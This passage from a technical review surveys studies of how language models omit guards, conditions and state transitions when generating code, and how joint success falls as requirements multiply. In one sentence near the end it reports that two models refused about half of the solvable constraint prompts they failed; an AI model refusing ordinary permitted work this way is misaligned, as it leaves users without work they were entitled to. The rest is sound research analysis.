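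The compilation rate is a reasonable guide to which model writes better Solidity, although it does not show what any particular contract lacks. Models whose contracts compiled most often also tended to write contracts that behaved most like the originals, and only the top two switched ranks in the input search. The results may understate how often models forget caller checks, because the modifiers they were given already contained many of those checks.

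### Simpler code from short descriptions

A more direct sign of missing logic would be generated code that does less than human-written code for the same job. Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Beyond Code Similarity*, using 500 functions from deployed contracts. They asked four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, to write each function from the short notice that explains it to users.

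The generated functions' cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code, averaged 2.5 to 2.6, compared with 3.08 for the originals. Every `require` adds one to this count, so a missing guard lowers it. The generated functions also used less gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, averaging 21,900 to 28,900 units per call compared with 34,600 for the originals.

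Salzano and colleagues attribute much of the difference to missing validation. In one of their examples, the original function for setting an amount rejects zero and any amount equal to the current one, stores the new amount, and then calls another function to update the prices. GPT-4o's version only rejects zero and stores the amount. Leaving out the second check and the price update doesn't cause a compiler error.

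But it isn't clear that the model left out anything it had been asked for. The notices could be as short as eight words, and a notice that does not mention the prices gives a model no reason to update them. When Salzano and colleagues added similar functions from other contracts to the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-v2's share of test calls with the right result rose from 21.7% to 45.2%, and the share of its functions that passed every test rose from 7.9% to 23.1%. Missing information evidently caused a large part of the original problem.

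Their own comparison of validation checks also weakens the explanation. They counted the `require` statements in the original and generated functions and found a statistically significant difference in only two of eight combinations of model and prompt, and both differences were small. In another example, GPT-4o added a check for zero that the original did not have. If the models wrote about as many checks as the human developers, the lower complexity must come largely from something else, such as missing branches for special cases. The counts also don't show whether the models wrote the right checks.

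The same experiment shows how much a compilation rate can depend on the setup. The functions could not compile on their own, so another model wrapped them in small contracts. Once wrapped, 198 of the originals compiled, but only 11 of the corresponding functions by Gemini 1.5 Flash did. With examples in the prompt, Gemini's count rose to 130. Its share of correct calls rose far less, from 25.6% to 37.0%.

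### Smart contracts from legal documents

Legal contracts state what the parties must and may do at greater length than a notice does. In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025) had four models each turn five legal contracts into smart contracts. All 20 smart contracts were syntactically valid, so a compiler would not detect any differences between them.

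To find the differences, Wijayakoon and colleagues worked with two lawyers to model each legal contract as a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the events that change them. From the diagram they listed every sequence of events that the contract allows, which they call its behaviors. They did the same for each smart contract and calculated its fitness:

F = |R ∩ Q| / |R|

R is the set of behaviors in the legal contract, and Q is the set in the smart contract. A behavior counts as shared only if the smart contract reproduces all its events in the right order and leaves the parties in the same legal position. A deadline, however, may pass without any code running. The table uses "duties" for what lawyers call obligations, because legal obligations are broader than the single checks and effects in the escrow's list. A power is a right to change another party's legal position, for example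 by blocking an account.

| Legal contract | Duties | Powers | Behaviors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza delivery | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Meat sale | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Digital currency terms | 0 | 7 | 12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy trading | 3 | 3 | 24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

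All the models got the simplest contract right, and none did well on the energy trading contract. Fitness follows the number of behaviors more closely than the number of duties and powers. The meat sale and energy trading contracts each have three duties and three powers, yet every model scored 0.24 on the meat sale and almost zero on energy trading. With only five contracts, this pattern is suggestive at best. One of the entries for the meat sale must be wrong, because 0.24 is not a whole number of twelfths.

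Three of the models scored zero on the digital currency because they wrote no pause function. The currency's terms let the issuer "change, suspend, or discontinue any aspect" of the service, which the Petri net represents as a power to pause the smart contract. All 12 behaviors end with a pause, so a contract without that function scores zero regardless of what else it implements. A single omission can therefore reduce fitness to zero, while it would lower an averaged score like the one in *SmartEval* only slightly.

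It is also debatable whether those models left out something the text required. The terms never mention pausing a smart contract, and an issuer could suspend its service by other means. Llama's contract had a clearer fault, because it lacked the caller checks needed to stop ordinary users from performing actions that belong to the issuer.

Before asking for the code, Wijayakoon and colleagues had the model list the parties, powers and obligations, then the deadlines, and then the penalties. Their results therefore cover omissions that remained after this preparation, and asking for the code directly might have produced worse results.

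### Compiling and passing tests in Java

The gap between compiling and working appears in Java as well as Solidity. He et al. wrote 30 small Java projects, such as a library system and a car rental system, with about 190 lines of code and 25 tests each. They asked seven models released between November 2023 and January 2025 to write the code, and measured how often a first attempt compiled and passed all the tests.

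When the models received only the requirements, none ever passed all the tests. This is weak evidence of missing behavior, because the tests call classes and functions by name and the models had to invent the names. Giving them a design diagram that included the names raised the pass rate to at most 3%. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, renamed `calculateTotalPrice` to `calculateTotalArtworkPrice`, so the test could not call it.

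The comparison is fairer when the models get a skeleton of the code and only have to fill in the main functions. In that setting, 100% of DeepSeek-R1's attempts compiled and 54% passed all the tests. For GPT-4o-mini, the model behind *SmartEval*, 93% compiled and 30% passed. For the smallest Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters, 63% compiled and 21% passed.

For GPT-4o-mini, the gap of 63 percentage points is an upper limit on the share of attempts that compiled but lacked something the tests cover. The true share is lower, because code can fail a test even when nothing is missing. In one project, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an extra line that automatically added an application worth 5,500 to the customer's list. The test then added the same application again, so the total was 11,000 instead of 5,500.

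### Counting missing conditions and steps by hand

Counting how many failures are omissions requires reading the faulty code. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, spent about 328 person-hours on 557 wrong solutions to 164 short Python tasks. The solutions came from six models released between March 2022 and May 2023, the best being the original GPT-4. Most of the faulty code ran without compilation errors.

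The error categories include a missing condition, one missing step and several missing steps. Across the six models, each of these was less common than an entirely wrong approach or an incorrect condition. Smaller models left out several steps more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

Code with several missing steps often passed some of the tests. One task was to split a text at its spaces, or at its commas if it had no spaces, or to count certain letters if it had neither. The model CodeGen wrote only the code for splitting at spaces, which passed every test whose text contained a space. Wang and colleagues also found 19 solutions that passed every test but were wrong. One, by GPT-3.5, converted numbers to another base but returned an empty string for zero.

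Long descriptions caused a different problem for these early models. Among failed tasks with descriptions over 150 words, 64% of the faults were what Wang and colleagues call garbage code, which did not address the task at all. Programs that look complete but lack one check come from more capable models.

In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024), Chen, Yu and colleagues did a similar analysis with newer models, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Over 2,268 Python and Java problems, they discarded only 27 solutions for errors that prevented compilation. Of the mistakes in the other faulty solutions, 14.24% were missing conditions and 1.88% were missing return statements, so roughly a sixth were clear omissions. Another 9.23% were partial implementations, which include flawed parts as well as missing ones.

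Even the figure of one sixth may overstate lost obligations, because Chen and colleagues count as missing both conditions that the problem stated and conditions that the chosen method needed to handle a special case. The problems were also short, so the figures cannot show whether omissions become more common as a program gains functions.

In one study of larger pieces of code, models rarely left out guards. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) covers whole classes, which are groups of related functions and data, written by GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With a plain prompt, the models produced between 4 and 50 cases of missing code, a category that includes renamed and partly finished functions. Input validation was missing in at most two cases for any model and workflow, and never for GPT-4o-mini. This contrasts sharply with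 the smart contract examples, though ordinary classes may simply need fewer such checks.

*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports that most failures in whole applications occurred in programs that already ran. The share of failures that are omissions varies widely across studies of coding agents, which can compile and test their work before submitting it. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), 32.4% of the requirements that agents failed to meet were entirely absent from the code and 21.7% were only partly implemented. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgraded existing software, 39% of 3,603 failed subtasks were due to wrong implementations, 28% to build errors and 23% to missing implementations. Missing implementations made up 36% of GPT-5.4's failed subtasks.

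These are shares of failures, so they can't show which model omits more. When a model stops making build errors, omissions will make up a larger share of its failures even if it omits no more than before.

The most recent count, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), followed agents through long chains of requests to change the same software. About one failure in seven was a missed requirement, though the share ranged from 8% for GPT-6.1 to 21% for Claude Opus 4.8. In 98% of these cases, the only tests that failed were the ones for the new behavior. The rest of the software still built and worked, so an agent that checked only for compilation errors and broken features would have found nothing wrong. Missed requirements stayed between 13% and 15% of failures as changes accumulated.

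## Accuracy as the number of states and transitions grows

A clean test of how program size affects accuracy would fix the number of states and transitions in advance and confirm that the specification mentions all of them before asking for the code. *LLM-FSM* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to this than *SmartEval* did. It tested 18 language models on implementing 1,000 generated state machines with 4 to 59 states each.

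The programs are hardware controllers written in SystemVerilog, a language for describing digital circuits. At each tick of its clock, a controller reads its input signals, sets its outputs, and either changes state or stays in the same one. The escrow contract, with four states and five transitions, would be among the smallest machines in the set.

### How LLM-FSM builds and checks its problems

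Each problem starts as a random graph with no meaning. A script divides the desired number of states into phases, each with one entry and one exit. Within a phase, it lays a chain of states from entry to exit, then adds forward branches, backward jumps and loops with set probabilities. It then links the phases in a cycle, so the machine can reach every state after a reset.

GPT-5 gives the graph a meaning. It picks a plausible device, names the states, and invents the signals and the condition for each transition. One graph became a controller that reads bursts of data from a flash memory chip. GPT-5 writes all this into a structured file, and a script checks that the file has exactly the same connections as the graph. If f maps each state in the graph to its named version, then for every pair of states u and v:

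(u, v) is a transition in the graph ⇔ (f(u), f(v)) is a transition in the file

Of 1,500 candidates, 1,411 passed. An existing tool, fsm2sv, then mechanically translated each file into SystemVerilog, so each reference program contains every transition in its file.

Wu and colleagues generate the execution test from the same file. For every transition from u to v, the test drives the machine from reset to u and supplies inputs that meet the transition's condition. It also adds random inputs and compares the outputs with those of the reference program at every tick. The test therefore tries every transition that a model might have left out, but it detects an extra transition only if some input happens to trigger it.

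The specification comes last. GPT-5 writes it in ordinary English from the file, listing every signal and describing the transitions without naming the states. To check that nothing was lost, a model converts the English back into a structured file, and fsm2sv turns that file into a second circuit. A solver then searches for a sequence of inputs on which the two circuits behave differently. If dₜ is true when their outputs differ at tick t, the solver looks for inputs that make this expression true:

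D = d₀ ∨ d₁ ∨ … ∨ d_T

Wu and colleagues discarded the 326 of 1,411 candidate problems that failed this check and drew their 1,000 problems from the rest. They also read 20 specifications by hand, and none was missing a state or transition.

*VeriLadder* (2026) tested whether a model could rebuild existing hardware designs from their written instructions. For state machines, the model succeeded 4.2% of the time with the original instructions and 65.6% of the time after the instructions were refined.

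The solver check also makes the largest problems easier, because it keeps only machines whose descriptions a model has already read correctly once. It passed 95.7% of the smallest machines, 82.1% of the medium ones and 62.4% of the largest, so accuracy on an unfiltered set would probably fall more steeply with size.

### Pass rates by size

A program passes if it compiles and gives the right outputs at every tick. The table shows the results when a model wrote SystemVerilog directly from the specification, with one attempt per problem.

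| States | Average transitions | Words in specification | Lines in reference program | Average of 18 models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–14 | 12 | 409 | 155 | 65.2% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| 14–27 | 32 | 780 | 302 | 41.2% | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| 27–59 | 65 | 1,265 | 501 | 21.5% | 70.0% | 59.8% |

All 18 models did worse at each step up in size. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of them, failed on 4.5% of the smallest machines and 30% of the largest. As with compilation, size alone should cause some decline, because one wrong transition is enough to fail a program.

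Results on small machines did not predict results on large ones very well. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 80.2% of the smallest problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 77.5%. On the largest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell to 9.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 39.6%.

From the smallest machines to the largest, the number of transitions increases more than fivefold, while the specifications and reference programs become three times as long. The specifications go from about 34 words per transition to about 19. LLM-FSM clearly shows that larger machines are harder, but it can't separate the effect of more transitions from the effects of a longer specification, fewer words per transition or a longer program.

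The output limit may also have caused a few of the failures on 500-line programs. Wu and colleagues allowed each model 16,384 tokens per answer. If that limit included the reasoning that some models write before answering, some answers could have been cut off.

### Missing, extra and reordered transitions

Wu and colleagues read a sample of the failed programs and found four kinds of error. Some programs had invalid syntax. Some got the timing wrong, for example by leaving a state one tick too early. Others had missing, extra or reordered transitions. Order matters because the code tests a state's conditions in sequence and takes the first transition whose condition holds. Format errors occurred when the task required a particular file layout or template.

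They did not report how common each kind was, or whether the proportions changed with machine size. Missing transitions are logic omissions in the sense used here, but these results don't show whether they caused most of the failures on large machines or only a few.

In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on smaller state machines. They extracted 80 machines, averaging about 8 states and 14 transitions, from open-source software for embedded devices such as drones and home automation systems. Each model drew a diagram of each machine from a written description. The diagrams contained 72% to 76% of the states and 56% to 69% of the transitions.

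When a diagram leaves out a state, it also loses every transition into or out of that state. If a diagram has three-quarters of the states and the missing ones are random, only about 56% of the transitions (0.75 × 0.75) will have both ends present. Missing states alone could therefore explain the whole difference between states and transitions, even if transitions are not otherwise easier to lose.

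Huang and colleagues also examined 50 incorrect answers, some of which had several faults. In 22% of them, the model had merged transitions that were separate in the description. In one description, the machine moved to different states after a successful and a failed loading step, and could retry after a timeout. The model's version had states for all these situations but lacked the separate conditional transitions between them. In 32% of the answers, the model included a condition but tested it at the wrong point.

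Some of these faults may begin with misreading. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested eight models on questions about the state machines of 16 internet protocols, with no code to write. The models did much better when they received a table of transitions than when they received the official text. Even with the table, they had trouble tracing paths of several steps.

### Writing the state machine first

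In one version of the LLM-FSM task, the model writes only the structured file and fsm2sv produces the SystemVerilog. On average, this made almost no difference to the pass rate. The 18 models passed 65.2% of the smallest problems, 38.5% of the medium ones and 23.5% of the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models can work out state-dependent behavior directly in code, without first specifying the state machine.

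The average does not show the large changes in individual models, some up and some down. On the largest machines, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 16.5% to 44.1%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 41.7% to 21.6%. GPT-5-mini also lost 22 points on the smallest machines, where it had done very well in SystemVerilog, so it more likely had trouble with the file format than with keeping track of transitions. The two strongest models improved slightly on the largest machines, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 70.0% to 72.1% and GPT-5 from 59.8% to 65.8%.

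Even the gains are hard to attribute to better planning. Because fsm2sv writes the final code, the model cannot make timing or syntax errors in SystemVerilog. A model that had to write the program from its own plan could still make those errors, and could also leave out part of the plan.

In a third version of the task, the models wrote SystemC, a C++-based hardware language, and the results show how much the output language can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 46.1% of the smallest problems and none of the largest. When it wrote the structured file from the same specifications, it passed 55.6% of the largest problems. It could evidently identify the requirements in many of those specifications, so a steep drop in accuracy as problems grow does not necessarily mean that a model missed requirements in the text.

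### Training on smaller machines and sampling repeatedly

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on small and medium machines helps with large ones. They trained three Qwen3 models on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct solutions, including its reasoning, and left out the largest machines. They then tested the models on problems held back from training.

| Model | Smallest machines, before → after | Medium machines, before → after | Largest machines, before → after |
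|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.9% → 31.3% | 4.5% → 10.4% | 0% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.4% → 14.9% | 6.0% → 16.4% | 4.5% → 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% → 85.1% | 23.9% → 67.2% | 4.5% → 34.3% |

The percentages are consistent with about 67 test problems per size group. If so, Qwen3-14B went from 3 correct programs to 23 on the largest machines, while the smaller models gained only two or three each. Training therefore helped Qwen3-14B even on machines larger than any it had trained on. It may have learned to keep track of more transitions, or only to avoid timing and syntax errors, which spoil programs of any size.

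Wu and colleagues also found that pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs is correct, rose steadily as k increased. Qwen3-14B solved considerably more problems in sixteen attempts without reasoning than in one attempt with reasoning. A model that fails on one attempt and succeeds on another can evidently implement the specification, but not reliably. However, pass@k relies on the reference test to identify the correct program, and someone with only a specification has no such test.

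### Industrial control programs

Programs for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory equipment, show a similar decline. A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs, and each such cycle is called a scan. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 301 tasks, most of them based on existing control programs, and had eight models write a program for each. The researchers ran every generated program alongside a reference program on the same inputs and compared all the outputs after every scan.

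| Lines in reference program | Tasks | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 points |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 points |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 points |
| More than 80 | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 points |

The last column shows how often programs that compiled still failed, which LLM-FSM's single pass rate does not show. This share rose from about one in 25 in the shortest group to one in three in the longest. Between the two longest groups, the compilation rate hardly changed, but the share of correct programs fell by another six percentage points. The faults that increase with length are therefore largely ones that a compiler does not detect.

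These groups are based on the length of the reference program, not the number of states, and a program may be long because it has many states or because it has a lot of arithmetic. The group with the longest programs contains only 27 tasks. All eight models did worse on that group than on the one with the shortest programs, so the overall decline is not due to one weak model.

Chen and colleagues classified 157 programs, written by five of the models, that ran to completion but gave wrong outputs. The largest categories were faults in updating outputs (27.4%), arithmetic or boundary errors (22.3%) and errors of timing or order (15.9%). None of the categories is for omissions, and some of the faults clearly were not omissions. For example, one of GPT-4o's programs was supposed to shift four stored bits along by one place. It included all four assignments but in the wrong order, so the new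 value overwrote every bit.

Many of the faults were also brief. In 98 of the 157 programs, the outputs matched the reference again by the final scan, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have missed these faults.

The same study proposes a method called CycleGen. The model writes a small set of tests from the specification, then writes five programs without seeing those tests. If a program does not compile, the model repairs it once using the compiler's messages. CycleGen then runs the programs on the tests and returns the one that does best. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31% but used about nine times as many tokens.

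Most of that gain came from having more attempts. Taking the first program that compiled out of five attempts, with no repairs or tests, gave 79.94%. Repairs raised this to 81.69%, and choosing programs by their test results added the rest. The tests were not very reliable. In a trial on 24 tasks, the reference program fully passed only 75 of 138 usable test suites.

About 12% of the programs that compiled misbehaved with or without CycleGen, so the net improvement came from getting more programs to compile. This comparison may slightly understate CycleGen's benefit, because the additional programs that compiled were probably for harder tasks. Still, it gives little reason to think that the method recovers obligations that the model overlooked.

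### Newer models and interacting rules

There appear to be no LLM-FSM results for models newer than the 18 in the original study, but results on other hardware tasks suggest that newer models would do better. Across those 18 models, LLM-FSM scores correlated strongly with scores on VerilogEval v2 (0.82) and RTLLM v2 (0.85), two sets of hardware problems written by people. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.3% of VerilogEval v2 and 81.3% of RTLLM v2, compared with 86.2% and 64.0% for GPT-5 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Part of the gain may come from the two compiler-guided repairs that Pan and colleagues allowed. Neither set is broken down by number of states, so it is unclear how much accuracy still declines as the number of states grows.

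The best models from the first half of 2026 made few errors on small state machines. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 such tasks from the original VerilogEval ten times each. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 95.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.9%, but GPT-5.4 passed only 68.1%. Some of these tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to size. In one, the machine has to check whether a signal was on in exactly two of the last three ticks, and the model must work out which states that requires. LLM-FSM's specifications, by contrast, describe the transitions one by one.

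How strongly the rules interact may matter as much as how many there are. *SmartEval*, LLM-FSM and the industrial tasks do not control for this. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) varied the number of rules in small simulated worlds where several rules could change the same quantity at once. A 7-billion-parameter model had to write all the rules as a single function. The function's predictions were always right with 4 rules, but only 53% were right with 8, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. The model was small, and each figure comes from only three programs. Because the rules' effects add up, one wrong rule could also make many predictions wrong.

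Much stronger models struggle when separate jobs interact. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested control programs in a simulated factory, allowing one attempt and no feedback. It graded task difficulty by how far the dependencies reached, regardless of code length or the number of devices. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of cases involving one basic function, 84.09% of cases combining several functions in one job, and 24.51% of cases where independent jobs had to share equipment. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than GPT-5.5 on the easiest tasks and worse on the hardest.

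These programs can fail for many reasons. Kim and colleagues illustrate one of them, a missing guard, with a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The program never checks the sensor that would confirm the grip, so if the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

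## How small error rates add up over many obligations

One missing check is enough to make a program wrong, as in the factory program that raised its lift without confirming the grip. A model can therefore rarely miss any one obligation and still get most programs wrong, if the programs have enough obligations. Joint satisfaction, the share of programs that meet every requirement, depends on the number of obligations and on per-obligation reliability, the probability that the model implements any one of them correctly.

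### From one obligation to a whole program

The probability that a program meets all n of its obligations is a product. It is the probability of meeting the first, multiplied by the probability of meeting the second when the first is in place, and so on:

P = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(n | 1, …, n−1)

This is true of any program. It becomes simpler if the obligations are independent, which means that success on some of them makes success on the others neither more nor less likely. Each factor is then just the reliability of one obligation. If every obligation also has the same reliability p, the result is

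P = pⁿ

The table applies this formula to the escrow contract's 25 obligations and to a contract with twice as many.

| Per-obligation reliability | Average errors in 25 obligations | All 25 correct | All 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 28% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.25 | 78% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.025 | 98% | 95% |

At 95% reliability, the model gets nearly 24 of the 25 obligations right on average. A judge who averages marks would probably give most of these contracts a good grade, but 72% would have at least one fault. To get 90% of escrow contracts entirely right, the model would need about 99.6% reliability.

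The number of obligations grows with the number of functions, since each function has its own guards and side effects. The escrow's functions have an average of five obligations each. The number of function-state pairs grows faster, because it is the number of functions multiplied by the number of states. In *SmartEval*, a specification in the low-complexity group has at most 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and one in the high-complexity group has at least 8 × 5 = 40.

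One state guard covers all the pairs for its function, so those 40 pairs are not 40 separate chances to forget something. But eight functions with five obligations each would also have 40 obligations. At 99% reliability per obligation, 67% of such contracts would be complete, compared with 86% of contracts with three such functions. Extra states mainly increase the damage from a missing guard. If a function should run in only one state, losing its guard lets it run in one wrong state in a two-state contract and in four wrong states in a five-state contract.

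### Testing the formula on state machines

The LLM-FSM results offer a rough test of the formula, because Wu and colleagues report the average number of transitions in each size group. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 95.5% of the smallest machines, which average 11.95 transitions. If a program fails only when at least one of its transitions is wrong, then p^11.95 = 0.955, and p is about 99.6%. The larger groups average 32.17 and 65.39 transitions, and raising p to those powers gives the predictions in the top row. The next three rows show the same calculation for other models, and the bottom row shows the average prediction for all 18 models.

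| Model | Medium machines, predicted | Medium machines, observed | Largest machines, predicted | Largest machines, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 79.3% | 78% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 79.6% | 68% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 54.7% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 59.8% | 25% | 39.6% |
| Average of 18 models | 40% | 41.2% | 22% | 21.5% |

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compounding accounts for about 18 of the 25.5 points lost between the smallest and largest machines. The rest might be because the model handled each transition less reliably in bigger machines. But the prediction is based on only 15 failures among 334 small machines. With 20 failures, the formula would have predicted 85% and 71%, and the prediction for the largest machines would nearly match the observed result.

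Claude's reliability also did not fall steadily with size. Its scores correspond to one wrong transition in about 260 for the smallest machines, one in 139 for the medium ones and one in 184 for the largest. The improvement from medium to largest may come from the solver check, which removed more than a third of the largest machines before the test.

Across the 18 models, the average prediction is within about a point of the observed result in both groups. Compounding alone can therefore explain the typical decline, but not the differences between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 did far worse on the largest machines than the formula predicts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better. The calculation also counts every failure as a wrong transition, although some programs failed because of syntax or timing.

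### Reliability under load

How reliably a model meets each obligation may depend on how many others it has to meet. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Instructions Multiply* by changing only the number of instructions given with a task. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and attached one to ten instructions to each, for example to include a keyword or avoid commas. They excluded instructions that contradict each other and used a program to check whether each response followed its instructions.

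*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time in these experiments. When given ten, it followed 85% of them on average, and all ten in 21% of its responses. If its reliability had stayed at 94% per instruction, the formula would predict that it followed all ten in 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of responses. At 85%, the formula predicts 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, close to the observed 21%. Compounding and the drop in reliability therefore each account for a large part of the fall from 94% to 21%.

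Harada and colleagues found the same for the six models in their prediction experiments. When they multiplied the success rates of instructions given alone, their predictions of the joint success rate at ten instructions were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with only 2 points when they used success rates from prompts that contained all ten. The product rule therefore works well within a model, but only with success rates from prompts of the same size. A model's success on an obligation in a short example is a poor guide to its success on the same obligation in a long specification.

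The ten models in the full study date from 2024 and early 2025. The reasoning models among them did better than comparable models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one in its reasoning before it wrote the answer.

Harada and colleagues also compared their program's verdicts with those of GPT-4o as a judge.

| Instructions | All followed, according to the program | All followed, according to GPT-4o |
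|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge missed many failures, and it missed more as the number of instructions grew. From five to ten instructions, joint success fell by 36 points as measured by the program but by only 16 as measured by the judge. *SmartEval* used a smaller model from the same family to grade its contracts. If that grader had the same weakness, the true decline between simple and complex specifications is steeper than the reported 15 points, though only execution tests could check this.

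### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint and combines 1 to 12 of them in each prompt. A prompt with four might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids one letter, has exactly three paragraphs, contains no long words and mentions "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 4,527 prompts. Programs did all 369,753 checks.

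The average pass rate for a single constraint in a set of k constraints followed a simple curve:

pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to sets of one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for sets of nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

Joint success, where a response meets every constraint, fell much faster than success on individual constraints. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. With twelve constraints, they met all twelve in 1.4% of responses. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the fifteen models, dropped below 50% joint success at seven constraints, and twelve of the models dropped below 50% at three or fewer.

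Compliance fell much more for some constraints than for others. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time across sets of all sizes. Compliance with an exact sentence count fell from 100% to 54%. Vasileva found that compliance tended to fall fastest for constraints that a model must track throughout the response. A guard in a program is a line in one place, so its nearest equivalent is probably the instruction to include certain words, for which compliance fell from 98% to 80%.

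Vasileva also measured whether constraints tend to fail together, using a correlation that is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The average over 601 pairs was only 0.067. The few high values occurred because failing one constraint automatically meant failing the other. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences also fails a requirement that the first letters of its sentences spell a five-letter word.

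### Why the pooled results do not fit the product

If failures are nearly independent, eight constraints that each pass 40.7% of the time should all pass about 0.407⁸ of the time, or less than 0.1%. The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Part of the explanation is that both figures are averages over fifteen very different models. Suppose one model has a reliability of 99% and another has 80%. They would meet all of 25 obligations 78% and 0.4% of the time, an average of 39%. But their average reliability is 89.5%, and 0.895²⁵ is only 6%. Averaging the reliabilities first makes the prediction too low because the strong model produces nearly all the successes. The same thing happens with LLM-FSM. Starting from the 18 models' average of 65.2% on the smallest machines, the formula predicts 32% and 10% for the larger groups, well below the observed 41.2% and 21.5%. The formula fits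 only when applied to each model separately.

Applying the formula to each of Vasileva's fifteen models and then averaging gives about 1.5% for eight constraints, which is far closer to 5.7% but still too low. Differences in difficulty between constraints can't explain the remaining gap. Mixing easy and hard constraints at random makes joint success no more likely than if all had the same average reliability, and in a fixed set the mix makes it less likely. For example, two constraints with reliabilities of 99% and 91% are both met slightly less often than two with reliabilities of 95%.

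The remaining difference most likely comes from responses that fail nearly every constraint at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, and otherwise the checker graded the whole response, including any reasoning. These failures lower the average pass rate a lot without affecting the other responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of all constraints and met every constraint in 39.4% of its responses. The second figure would be much lower if constraints failed independently.

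GPT-5.5's failures clustered to some extent too. In sets of six, it met 85.8% of the constraints. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six about 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. It is fair to call pairs of constraints nearly independent, but even a weak correlation can greatly change the chance of meeting a long list of them. For example, if a correlation of 0.067 arose because some responses were better than others throughout, a model that meets each constraint 40% of the time would meet all eight in a set about 0.4% of the time instead of 0.07%.

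### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tested three ways of improving joint success, each on three models, and measured the number of constraints at which joint success first dropped below 50%.

Planning made no consistent difference. Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were told to write a plan before answering, and a control condition gave them the same number of tokens without asking for a plan. The pass rate for single constraints was almost the same in both conditions, following 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1) with the plan and 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1) without it. GPT-5.5 fell to the 50% mark one constraint earlier when it planned. GPT-5.5 and one other model wrote a plan every time, and the third did so 56% of the time, so the models weren't simply ignoring the instruction.

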